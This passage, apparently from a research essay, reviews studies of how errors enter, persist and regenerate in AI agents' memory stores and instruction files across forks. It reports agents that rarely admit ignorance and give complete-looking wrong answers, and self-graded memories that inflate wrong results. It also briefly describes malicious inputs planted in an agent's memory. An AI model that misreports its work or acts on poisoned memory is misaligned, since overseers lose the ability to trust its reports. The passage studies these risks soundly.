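The researchers conclude that editing old notes is the most damaging step. Forbidding edits while still allowing deletion raises success by about 21 points. But hiding the old notes from an agent that can only add notes raises success by 20 points, so the influence of old notes on new ones seems to do about as much harm as editing. The append-only restriction by itself raises success by only 7 points. That may be chance, since success with free rewriting varied by about as much between runs and the paper reports no repeats for the restricted versions.

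Writing a note for the first time does little damage by comparison. The 76.6% is for raw records that contain the solution as program code. With records in ordinary language, the agent reached 70.4%, almost exactly the same as with notes written without seeing the old ones. Most of the damage therefore comes from the model repeatedly reworking its own earlier text. The handover chains in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* support this. On the tasks where the two strongest models lost most, access to the full record removed 70% and 82% of the loss.

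Hiding the old notes from the model is not a practical remedy, because the model then repeats itself. When it handled eight puzzles at a time, it built up almost five times as many notes as a model that could see the old ones, and they eventually overflowed its context window (the amount of text it can read at once). The advantage of hiding the notes also disappeared with these larger batches. One explanation is that old notes mislead the model but also help it see where new material belongs, and that their misleading effect has less chance to compound over 50 updates than over 400.

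The control with raw records also did well in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Over four repeats, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of the chores without memory and 91% with records of earlier tasks. With notes from each of three published consolidation methods, it completed between 57% and 75%. Each record was itself a summary of a single task, which again suggests that shortening one record does little harm. But in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, a consolidation method beat the records for two of four models.

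### Chains of rewritten text

In a transmission chain, as in the game of telephone, each model receives only the text the previous one wrote and passes on its own version. No new experience comes in, so any change in the content is due to the rewriting.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They scored each version from 0 to 1 for agreement with the facts of the original. The average loss per round ranged from 0.004, for news articles translated through French, to 0.04, for book extracts translated through Thai. The higher rate can't hold for a whole chain, because the score would reach zero after 25 rounds. By round 100 of one chain, a lorry driver's fine for dropping stone slabs on a passing car had become a compensation payment to a small car that had hit a rock and exploded.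 These models were weak even for 2025, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest.

Stronger models also damage texts when the work is harder than translation. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each expense category, then merges the files. A perfect model would return the original document after ten such pairs, but the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 after the first pair, 79.4 after the fifth and 71.5 after the tenth.

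That is a loss of almost 3 points per edit at the start and 0.3 at the end. The score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't fall over the last pair. But the texts may not have stabilised, because the scores are averages over many kinds of document, and a badly damaged document has less left to lose. Other documents were barely damaged, and 17 of the 19 models returned Python programs essentially intact.

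Levelling off is clearer in the much longer chains that Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran for *Lost Before Translation*. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite a 195-word news article 100 times in succession, and ran 100 such chains. About nine of the article's 26 checkable facts and other details survived. Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 rewrites, which works out at roughly 5% of the remaining details per rewrite. After that the content hardly changed. The text shrank to about 50 words, and the model mostly deleted details rather than replacing them. The instruction was to share "the important parts", so the researchers had asked for some of this loss.

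The name of the town survived in every chain, but half the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after a single rewrite. The same loss could mislead an agent that relies on a memory store. In the price-list example, an agent might first write that the server may refuse uploads before 02:20 and that this needs checking. One rewrite could turn the guess into a rule, and a successor would have no reason to test it.

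Repeated paraphrasing also stabilizes. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes 15 rounds of successive paraphrasing in which the texts fell into a short, recurring cycle rather than drifting ever further from the original. Switching between prompts or models barely disturbed the cycle.

These results suggest that a text changes until it resembles what the model would tend to write, and then changes little. Zhang explains the decay of notes in a similar way. Each rewrite is a new sample from the model, so surprising details tend to drop out and the notes drift towards the kind of lesson the model typically writes. Zhang nevertheless argues that an agent's memory has no stable end point. The two views are compatible, because a transmission chain receives nothing new, whereas the model has to fit new records into an agent's memory at every consolidation.

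In one ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano rewrote a store of notes 200 times as new records arrived. The strongest of three models that used the store completed 41 of 48 chores with the original notes and 22 with the final ones, compared with 19 without any memory. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes opened with nearly the same advice to switch on a desk lamp, which applies to only one of the six types of chore. Duplicates had displaced more useful notes, including one that explained why cooling an object takes fewer steps than heating it.

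### What this means for *U*

Since an agent's *U* depends on the work it does between two forks, it has at least two parts:

*U* = (tasks × errors per task) + (consolidations × errors per consolidation)

Here "errors" means the average number of new harmful errors. Over 400 tasks, an agent that consolidates its store after every task does so 400 times, while one that waits for batches of 32 does so about 13 times. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, free rewriting in batches of 32 gave 59.0% success after 400 puzzles, compared with 43.2% when the memory was updated after every puzzle. Batch size affects more than the number of consolidations, because larger batches also make it easier for the model to group records correctly, but the same experience can clearly lead to quite different amounts of damage.

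None of these studies reports *U*, but *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* comes closest. Its tasks are small artificial worlds with about six known rules each, so each rule can be marked as right, wrong or absent in a note. In the later notes of gpt-6.1-sol, 6% of the rules were wrong, and 60% of the wrong ones reappeared in the next note. If the share of wrong rules was steady, new ones must have replaced the 40% that did not reappear. That gives 5.8 × 0.06 × 0.4, or about 0.14 new wrong rules per handover. For gpt-6-astra, with 4% wrong and 49% of those repeated, the same calculation gives about 0.12.

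The estimate of one new false rule every seven or eight generations applies only to that set-up, where each agent plays one short game and leaves a 300-character note. It also includes false rules that did no harm. The length limit probably helped to remove errors, because each agent had to leave most things out. A fork that inherits a whole memory store has no such limit, and a false note may return after someone has deleted it.

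Better models won't necessarily bring *U* down to a fixed low value, because operators give them harder work. In the worlds where chains of gpt-6.1-sol lost the most, 18% of the claims in their later notes were false, compared with 8% in the worlds where they lost nothing.

We cannot work out *U* from a fall in success either, because the fall depends on how much harm each error does. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Zhang and colleagues raised an agent's success by deleting a single note that had led it to keep clicking through to the next page instead of buying. An agent with ten milder errors in its memory might have scored the same as the agent with that one note. It is also unclear what to count as an error. Geneticists count a deleted gene as a mutation, so the lost note about joined grids should arguably count too, even though nothing false replaced it.

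Errors in a store may also violate Haigh's assumption that they arrive independently. In another ALFWorld run, a single consolidation replaced 50 notes with one all-purpose procedure, and the three models that used the store completed 6 to 13 fewer of the 48 chores. An average over many generations would hide such an event. An operator who wants to know *U* has to measure it on the agent's own kind of work, with a fixed number of tasks and consolidations between forks. The measurement also needs enough parallel forks to detect the rare consolidation that ruins a store.

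## How a mistake is inherited and regenerated

An error in an agent's notes can outlast that agent in two ways. In direct inheritance, a successor finds the false note in its memory store and acts on it. In regeneration, the note influences how an agent does a task, and a later agent reads the raw record of that task and draws the same false conclusion. Deleting the note ends direct inheritance, but later agents can still regenerate the error from records of tasks the note influenced.

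### One false note in three forks

Suppose the price-list agent still has its false note that the server refuses uploads before 02:20. Consolidation has deleted the record from 14 March, the only evidence that file size might be the real cause. The operator forks the agent and runs Fork 1 for a month in which every file happens to be small. The operator then notices that the note is false, deletes it and starts Fork 2 from the cleaned store. Fork 3 later starts from Fork 2's store. The outcome depends on whether the store keeps raw records.

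| Agent | Store with notes only | Store with notes and raw records |
|---|---|---|
| Fork 1 | Waits until 02:20 every night. The operator then deletes the note. | Does the same, and adds 30 records that read "Waited until 02:20, sent file, loaded." The operator then deletes the note. |
| Fork 2 | Uploads at 02:00 without trouble. | Consolidates the 30 records into a new note: "Wait until 02:20 before uploading." |
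| Fork 3 | Gets a time-out on an 80 MB list and looks for the cause. | Gets a time-out on the same list at 02:20 and concludes that it should have waited longer. |

All 30 records are true, so an operator who searched the store for false statements after the deletion would find none. The records still mislead because Fork 1 never tried an earlier hour, so they include no case that could contradict the rule. Exposing the error takes new evidence, such as the result of uploading a small file at 02:00.

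Genetics has no counterpart to regeneration. A genome keeps no record of what the organism did under the influence of its genes, so a fault repaired by a back mutation can return only through a new mutation. In an agent, a correction may be temporary because raw records can allow a deleted note to return. Yet raw records did better than notes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments because they are not rewritten.

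### Acting on an inherited note

Experiments with planted errors show that agents act on false entries. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers distorted records in an agent's memory during long conversations, and 80% of the distorted records were still there at the end. The agent failed 43 percentage points more often than in a control without distortions, and it quoted the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers. The harm depended on whether the agent had other evidence.

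A false claim can also survive when an agent rewrites its memory. *KEEPER* (2026) calls this "self-consistency bias" and gives an example in which the new version keeps both a valid fact and a false one. An operator who searches for the exact wording of a false note may therefore miss it in a later generation.

The harm a false note does depends on whether the agent would otherwise have had a correct note or none. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou had GPT-5.5 write pairs of notes on the same subjects, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of phone apps. It completed 23% without notes, 40% with the correct notes and 20% with the incorrect ones.

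Out of 30 tasks, agents with incorrect rules completed about one fewer than agents with no rules, which could easily be chance, and six fewer than agents with correct rules. Most of the harm came from lacking the right rule, which supports counting a lost note as a harmful error.

### How a deleted note comes back

Wang and colleagues call regeneration "error reproduction". In their definition, an agent uses a note containing an error to do a task and stores a record of the task, and a later agent derives from that record a new note with the same error. They distinguish this from error propagation, in which the agent retrieves and reuses the old note.

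To follow the process, they label each record with the notes that the agent had in view during the task. Those notes count as parents of any new note drawn from that record. In the price-list example, the deleted note is a parent of Fork 2's note, although Fork 2 never saw it. The researchers then flag notes that seem to lower success and split the chance of regeneration into three parts:

- *q* is the probability that the agent, when it writes a new note, reads at least one record made with a flagged note in view.
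- α is the probability that the new note is flagged too, given that the agent has read such a record.
- η is the probability that such a flagged note gets into the store. A checker might reject it, for instance.

The probability that one attempt to write a note adds a flagged note by this route is *q* × α × η. With *q* = 0.3, α = 0.4 and η = 0.5, the probability is 0.06, so an agent that writes 50 notes between forks would add an average of three flagged notes per generation this way.

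The old note may not have caused all three, because agents also write bad notes from unaffected records. If 25% of the notes drawn from those records are also flagged, the affected records raise the rate by only 15 percentage points. The number due to regeneration is then 50 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.5, or about 1.1 per generation. This is why Wang and colleagues warn against reading α as the number of offspring of a bad note, or as a rate of growth.

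The three parts also correspond to different interventions. Leaving affected records out of consolidation reduces *q* to zero, and a checker that rejects every flagged note reduces η to zero. Deleting only the parent changes neither the records nor any notes already drawn from them.

Regeneration would also break the assumption in Haigh's model that *U* is the same whatever the load. A store with more false notes produces more affected records, which may produce more false notes. *U* would then rise with the load, and a lineage that had begun to decay would decay faster.

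### Who decides that a task went well

An agent can regenerate a mistake more easily when it mistakes a failure for a success, or misjudges why it failed. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of a task that forbids paying for a changed reservation with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects the payment. The agent may then conclude that it did the steps in the wrong order, and store advice to reorder them and try the prohibited payment again.

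In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the simulation reported whether a task had succeeded. Agents in real use often have only their own judgement or another model's. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that such grading overrates wrong answers. The agent stores the scores with the answers and later treats the overrated ones as trusted precedents. More capable graders were more accurate, but their mistakes still tended to coincide with the agent's.

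The same researchers tested the effect on BIRD, a set of tasks that require writing database queries. Accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% after they lowered the scores of suspect entries. Self-graded memory was slightly better than none, but its errors cancelled much of the possible gain.

Testing a new note only on the task it came from is not enough either, because the rule about 02:20 would pass that test every time. According to *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), many lessons help on similar tasks but do harm just outside the range where they apply, especially if they are worded broadly. Errors accumulated when agents kept adding lessons chosen only because they improved results on the original task.

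### Four memory designs over ten rounds

An agent may do better without stored notes if those notes pass on errors. Wang and colleagues tested this with three models in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which simulate household chores, online shopping and school science. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

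They compared a new design, which they call Anti-Persistence, with agents that kept raw records, notes or both. An Anti-Persistence agent stores only records and outcomes. Before each task, it either reads relevant records as they are or uses them to write temporary guidance, which may describe a pattern of actions that worked, outline a strategy or list mistakes to avoid. The software picks the option that has done best on similar tasks and discards any guidance afterwards.

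The table gives the average success over all nine combinations of model and simulation after ten rounds.

| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Notes | 49.0% |
| Records and notes | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with guidance discarded after use | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory was better than none on average, so these agents gained more from their notes than they lost through errors in them. Discarded guidance beat plain records by 6.4 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about inheritance because neither design stores notes. The lead comes from writing fresh guidance and choosing when to do so.

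The comparison between records alone and records with notes is more relevant. Adding notes lowered average success by about four points, with declines in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions involved Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest of the three models when run without memory, which did better with notes in WebShop and ScienceWorld. In ScienceWorld, records with notes also beat the new design, by 56.3% to 54.1%. A stronger model may write better notes or be better at ignoring bad ones.

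In a more direct test, the researchers let agents write guidance in the same way but either discard it or store it for later tasks.

| Model and simulation | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

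Discarding the guidance was better than storing it in all four cases. For Llama-4-Scout, the weaker model, storing it removed essentially all the benefit of memory. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, storing it lowered performance by three to seven points. The harm from an inherited note seems to depend heavily on the model that reads it.

These results show that stored guidance can do harm, but they don't distinguish direct inheritance from regeneration, because storing guidance makes both possible. Errors may not be the only cause of the harm. In another WebShop test, GPT-5.5 checked each new note before it was saved. For an agent that kept only notes, this raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But giving a fixed set of checked notes to an agent that otherwise discarded its guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

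No new notes could be added to that set, so regeneration within it can't explain the loss. General notes may fit a task less well than guidance written for it, or they may take up room that better material would have filled.

### Do bad notes have bad descendants?

Wang and colleagues also looked for regeneration in the family trees of notes. After the runs, they flagged a note if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where an agent had retrieved it than on those where it had not. In most of six combinations of model and simulation, notes with a flagged parent were more often flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld.

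Regeneration would produce this pattern, but other explanations also fit. If one kind of chore is especially hard, agents will often fail with notes about it in view, because they retrieve those notes mainly when they face that chore. New notes about the chore come from records of the same hard tasks, so parent and descendant notes both get flagged even if everything in them is true.

The flags are also noisy, because a note needed only three retrievals to qualify. If half of all tasks succeed, a harmless note with exactly three retrievals has an even chance of being flagged, since it is flagged when at most one of the three tasks succeeds. The researchers give no group sizes and call the results associations. Their formula shows only that regeneration is possible when *q*, α and η are all above zero, and they stress that it does not prove that errors inevitably grow over many rounds.

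A stronger test would be to plant a false note, let an agent work with it, delete it, and check whether it reappears more often than it arises in a control group that never had it. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with conversations.

### Tracing one error through a conversation

Researchers built 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns, in which one model played the user and another played the assistant. At the third turn, they replaced the assistant's answer with one that contained an error or with a matching correct one. The error could reach later turns through the assistant's memory, which the software updated after every turn, or through the user's next question, for example if the user took the wrong answer for granted.

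To separate these pathways, Xiao and colleagues ran each conversation in four versions, giving the wrong answer to only the memory, only the simulated user, both or neither. The versions were otherwise the same at the start, so any later difference in errors is an effect of the planted error.

When the error was in both pathways, it appeared in the assistant's next ordinary reply 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version for one model, and 64 points more often for the other. Twelve turns later, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in memory, and direct questions about the subject could still elicit it after it had disappeared from ordinary replies. Even when the assistant no longer stated the error, the probabilities it assigned to possible answers could still be skewed towards the wrong one.

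An operator who selects forks by their ordinary work will miss any error that the work has not involved recently, and may copy it into every successor. The operator would find more errors by asking each fork directly about the contents of its memory store.

The memory pathway had the stronger and longer-lasting effect, while the question pathway's effect depended more on whether the user came back to the subject. Their combined effect was usually no greater than the sum of their separate effects, and often smaller, probably because a second pathway can add little when the error is already present. Errors about a user's preferences lasted longest in one model, and errors about plans lasted longest in the other.

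In a separate experiment with one of the models, Xiao and colleagues restored a clean version of the conversation, the memory or both shortly before the third turn after the error. They then asked direct questions over the remaining turns.

| Repair | Remaining excess of wrong answers (percentage points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Conversation only | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 | 70.2% |
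| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

Cleaning only the memory left 30% of the effect, because the error was still in the conversation. The old conversation plays the same role as the 30 records in the price-list example. The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant wrote the error back into its memory or only read it again in the conversation, so it is better evidence for the first step of regeneration than for the whole cycle.

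Giving a fork only the memory store removes the old conversation as a source of errors. If the fork also inherits the transcript, as in Amazon's L3M, both the store and the transcript remain sources of errors.

The absolute figures need some caution. The analysis included only the 120 to 125 conversations per model in which the planted error had entered the memory, so the results measure how errors persist but not how often they get in. Both assistants were also small models with 7 billion weights, much weaker than those behind most current agents.

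### Does inheritance dilute errors?

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of security risks by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), makes the strongest claim about inherited memory, which is that what an agent acquires passes to its offspring "without recombination or dilution". The claim is mainly about privacy, since a late descendant may carry traces of the users of all its ancestors, but the survey describes malicious memories in similar terms. If the claim also held for ordinary errors, forked agents would meet two of the conditions for a ratchet: memories would not recombine, and errors would rarely be corrected.

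For the act of forking, the claim is right. Copying one store involves no second parent and leaves nothing out. But the absence of recombination is a choice by the operator. The survey itself describes an agent system, Hermes, with a component that reviews and merges skills from several agents. (That component checks form rather than safety, so it can also spread a bad skill.)

The claim about dilution is less accurate, because a memory store changes while an agent works. Lin and colleagues themselves cite evidence that notes about safety can be overwritten or diluted as an agent collects notes about completing tasks. If so, false notes can fade in the same way.

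Xiao and colleagues compared two kinds of memory. The planted error gradually disappeared when the software kept rewriting one running memory, but it stayed when the software stored every exchange as a separate entry. Consolidation therefore removes some errors, although it also creates them.

*RoMeRL* (2026) gives a mathematical limit on errors in memories that replace their entries. If each update has at least a 20% chance of clearing a given error, the error lasts at most five updates on average. If each update also has at most a 5% chance of spoiling a sound entry, the long-run share of false entries can't exceed 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, so errors level off. The result assumes that these chances stay the same, but regeneration could change them.

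As evidence of lasting corruption, Lin and colleagues tried 40 malicious inputs on Hermes, all of which left something behind in the system through its automatic learning process. This shows how easily an attacker can get material into such a store, but the test did not follow the material through generations of forks. They calculated their figure of a 40% loss of safety after 50 generations from an assumed loss of 1% per generation.

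A store that never deletes anything seems to fit their description best. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such a store, starting with ten records about an invented fact, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, had a model answer a question from them, and added the answer to the store, which ended with 160 records.

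Of 220 runs, 173 ended with a mostly false store and 39 with less than a third of the records false. Only eight ended in between, so an average over all runs would describe almost none of them. The more false records the model's input contained, the more likely it was to add another, so small early differences grew. Dilution worked in both directions. In some runs true answers came to far outnumber the original errors, and in most the one true record ended up among more than a hundred false ones.

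Separate forks of the same agent can therefore end up with mostly true or mostly false memories. Early intervention helped most. In a small set of runs, adding a fixed number of verified records at the start left 20% of stores mostly false, compared with 40% when the same number was added at the end. Admitting only answers that agreed with the majority raised the share of false records to about 99% in every model's stores, because the majority was false.

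These figures depend on the software choosing records at random. When it instead ranked them by similarity to the question, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by as much as 50 percentage points. Starting with nine false records in ten is also far worse than what most agents would inherit.

Models are also less likely to repeat a falsehood about a fact they have learned well. In a version of the experiment with real facts, such as the capitals of countries, Chen and colleagues gave models only records that contained the falsehood. The models repeated it 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% for those they had learned best. A note about one supplier's server concerns something that no model learned in training, so a successor has little besides the store to check it against.

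## What has been measured in long-running agents

Experiments with planted errors and short runs show how a mistake can spread, but not how many mistakes an agent collects over months of work. The evidence on that comes from simulations and from records of agents in real use. In simulations, researchers write the agent's whole history, so they know the right answer to every question. Records from real use are closer to what an operator faces, but nobody controlled the conditions, and it is often unclear which notes were true. None of these studies forked an agent, but their findings still apply to lineages, because errors come from the work, not the copying.

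### Fifty simulated sessions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a test of how an agent's memory declines with use. A simulated user talks to an assistant over 50 sessions, or 200 in some experiments, about topics such as household budgets, research papers or a software project. The first eight sessions contain facts about the user, such as a library membership number. Later sessions mention similar facts about other people, and some of the user's details keep changing. At ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50, the researchers question the agent and mark its answers by fixed rules. They covered six such scenarios, ten memory systems and six models.

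They distinguish four kinds of decline:

- **Compression:** the memory loses facts as a model writes and rewrites it. The measure is the share of facts missing from the memory at session 50.
- **Interference:** a fact is still in the memory, but similar entries crowd it out. The measure is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still there.
- **Revision:** a detail has changed, and the agent answers with an older value. The measure is the share of changed details for which this happens.
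- **Maintenance:** an operation on the memory removes facts. The operation they tested was replacing the model that maintains the memory, and the measure is the extra loss compared with a run without the replacement.

The memory systems failed in very different ways. These are the results for six of them when they ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

| Memory system | How it works | Facts lost | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Outdated answers |
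|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Stores every exchange and searches them | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | Stores exchanges with topic summaries and a user profile | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| SimpleMem | Extracts short entries and plans its searches | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
| Self-managed | The model adds, rewrites and deletes notes after each session | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Summarize | Rewrites the old memory and the new session into a new memory | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
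| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and folds older ones into a summary | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

MemoryOS lost no facts, but it gave an outdated value for 85% of the details that had changed. Consolidating rarely gave an outdated value, but it lost nearly all the facts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system is best on every measure. However, SimpleMem lost nothing and gave few outdated answers with this model, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. When gpt-6-luna had the whole history in its prompt, it answered 94% of the fact questions correctly at session 50, so most of the decline comes from the memory systems rather than the model's ability to answer from the history.

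The worst figures are partly due to a harsh test. The software limited each summary to about 2% of the words it replaced, so Consolidating had to drop most of its input. Each changing detail also went through 24 versions in 50 sessions, and few real details would change that often.

Better models improved accuracy only when the model managed its own notes. With self-managed notes, accuracy on the facts at session 50 was 19% for gpt-4o-mini, a model from 2024, but 87% for gpt-6-luna and 92% for Claude Haiku 5.5. With Consolidating, none of the three got above 8%. Self-managed notes worked better for gpt-6-luna here than for the puzzle-solving agents of Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because recording a stated fact takes less judgement than inferring a rule.

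### What a fork would inherit

A fork inherits its parent's memory store, so a wrong answer matters to a lineage mainly when its cause is in the store. To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues replaced the agent's search in one condition with one that always returns the relevant entries from the store. If the agent then answers correctly, the store was intact and the search had failed. In another condition, they gave the agent the relevant passages from the original conversations. If the agent answers correctly only with these passages, the store has lost or garbled the information.

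In one case, the user's budget app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank. Much later, the user mentioned that an acquaintance's app, CoinWatch, worked with StarlingBank. At session 50 the researchers asked which bank the user's app worked with, and six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. The perfect search corrected three of them, and the other three answered correctly only when given the original conversation.

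Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from each exchange, was one of those three. It had stored an entry saying that "it" integrates with StarlingBank, without recording which app "it" was, and no entry connected ZephyrBank with PennyTrack. A fork would inherit these gaps, and better search could not fill them. A fork of the Naive RAG store would inherit all the information needed to answer, and would answer correctly once its operator improved the search.

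Compression and maintenance corrupt the stored memory, so the losses they cause add to the load of errors. Interference is mostly a failure to find intact entries. It recurs in every fork because the fork inherits the competing entries, but it is reversible.

An agent can give an outdated answer because its search missed the current value or because its memory never recorded it. A system that keeps every version still has the current value, but a search may not return it. In a 200-session test, Naive RAG gave the current value 96% of the time when a detail had gone through 10 versions and 32% of the time when it had gone through 30, because there were then more versions than one search returned. A system that rewrites its memory may have failed to record the change, and its forks would then inherit the old value as if it were true.

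The measures don't perfectly separate corruption from failed searches. A fact counts as stored if its value appears anywhere in the memory, so some of the measured interference is corruption. In session 4 of one history, the user mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence. An agent that managed its own notes with gpt-4o-mini recorded VelvetEssence as a shop. The fact still counted as stored because the name was in the memory, but from session 12 the agent named a neighbour's favourite brand instead.

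After session 24, the same agent deleted 86 notes in one update and kept five. A fork from session 20 would have inherited a garbled note about the brand, and a fork from session 25 would have inherited none. None of the four measures counts false notes added by a model, so AgingBench is better evidence about lost and garbled facts than about invented ones.

The decline is also hard for an operator to see. As the history grew, agents using Naive RAG rarely admitted they didn't know, and increasingly gave another person's details. Agents failed more often at tasks that depended on a stored fact, such as writing an email to the user's nutritionist, than when asked for the fact directly. Most of the failed replies still looked complete. An operator who compares forks by skimming their work would miss many of these errors, which weakens selection.

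### When a new model takes over the memory

An operator may start a successor on a newer model than its parent used. Zhu and colleagues simulated part of this change. At session 30, they had another model from the same company take over maintaining the memory, while the old model kept answering questions. Systems that search a store of exchanges or extracted entries kept almost exactly as many facts as before.

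When a new model took over a memory that it rewrites, the share of early facts kept moved towards the level that the new model reaches on its own. When gpt-6-luna took over self-managed notes from gpt-4o-mini, the memory kept 21 percentage points more of its early facts than when gpt-4o-mini carried on. When gpt-4o-mini took over from gpt-6-luna, the memory kept 18 points fewer than when gpt-6-luna carried on. These are averages over 18 histories, and single histories varied by more than these averages.

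A newer model can lose more facts from memory than an older one. With the Consolidating design and no change of model, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. When Haiku 5.5 took over from Haiku 4.5, the share of early facts kept in memory was 64 percentage points lower than when Haiku 4.5 stayed. A model change can thus do more damage in 20 sessions than the old model would have done in 50. In a lineage, *U* can jump in the generation where the model changes, even if the operator changes nothing else.

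### Instruction files that keep growing

Many software projects keep a file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. People and agents both edit these files, and every new session inherits the result, much as a fork inherits notes. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public code repositories. The average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its history. Excluding mass rewrites, each change added an average of 4.7 more instructions than it removed. Of the 1,576 repositories with more than one version to compare, 64% gained instructions and 27% lost some.

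Chakrabarti's explanation is that people and agents forget why they added an instruction. They usually add one after something goes wrong, but only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason. Anyone who wants to delete an instruction has to find out whether the agent still needs it.

Removing an instruction doesn't reliably show whether it is needed. Suppose the price-list agent has two instructions, "Split large price lists" and "Keep every upload under 50 MB." Removing either changes nothing, because the other still prevents the time-outs, but removing both brings them back. To be certain which instructions are surplus, a maintainer would have to test all 2^*n* combinations of *n* instructions, or about 550 billion for the median file, which has 39. Adding an instruction is always easy, so the file grows. If the file records the reason for an instruction, a single check may be enough to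 tell whether it is still needed.

The deletion rates fit this account. In the fitted model, the chance that someone deletes an instruction is about 6% at the first change to the file after the instruction is added, and falls by about a fifth with each change after that, so about 75% of instructions would never be deleted individually. Two thirds of the instructions that did disappear were lost in mass rewrites, which removed at least three quarters of a file at once.

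After a mass rewrite, the files started to grow again. Rewrites had removed 60% of the instructions that were later restored to a file, so they probably delete useful instructions along with surplus ones. Chakrabarti calls this cycle a ratchet, but it differs from Muller's because a rewrite can reset a file's size at any time.

Chakrabarti also tested whether the deletion rate falls because bad instructions are deleted early and only good ones remain, but a statistical version of this explanation fitted the data worse. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if they remembered the reasons for their own better. This evidence is correlational, but in a simulation that supports it, models that recorded their reasons kept their instructions close to the necessary minimum. Without recorded reasons, more capable models accumulated more surplus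 instructions. After 15 rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1.7 times as many instructions as the reference set, and Claude Opus 5 had 6.7 times as many.

### Whether growth means error

Chakrabarti counted instructions without testing whether they were true. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) tested two kinds of claim against the code. They checked 41,090 statements about file and folder locations from 3,346 projects. About 5% pointed to places they couldn't find, but they estimate that only 2.2% were real errors. This is similar to the 3.5% in README files, which developers write for people. Projects averaged 12 such statements each, so there was roughly one wrong location for every four projects.

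The number of errors in a file can grow without the file becoming mostly wrong. But load is the number of errors, not their share of the statements, so if the error rate stays at 2.2% while the file triples in length, the load triples too.

Correction was also common. When moving code made a statement false, someone fixed the statement in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit (a saved set of changes). Back mutations are much rarer than such corrections. However, a wrong location is an easy error to find because anyone can look for the folder.

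The other kind of claim was a rule about which parts of a program may use which other parts. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules when they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. Many were a team's goals for the code's structure rather than mistakes, but an agent that reads one as a description of the code will still be misled.

The harm from a stale instruction depends on the task. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested three cases, and agents followed the outdated instruction in two of them. One outdated instruction gave the wrong folder for a certain kind of file. When a bug report mentioned that kind of file in general terms, Claude Haiku 5.5 used the wrong folder in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 19 of 20. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku used the wrong folder in 4 runs and Sonnet in 12. The *s* of a false note is therefore an average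 over the tasks an agent happens to get, and an operator can't determine it from the note alone.

A file can also lower an agent's success when everything in it is true. Chakrabarti cites research showing that models follow instructions less reliably as they are given more of them. One surplus instruction probably does too little harm to notice, like the mild mutations that escape selection in Haigh's model.

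### False beliefs in deployed agents

The longest public record of agents that keep their own memories comes from the AI Village, which the research project AI Digest has run since April 2025. Its agents each have a computer and a memory, share a group chat, and pursue goals such as organising an event. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), an agent takes up to about 40 actions per session and then adds to its memory, rewriting it if it has become too long. The Village is not a controlled experiment. Language models also wrote some of the published summaries, and AI Digest warns that these may contain mistakes.

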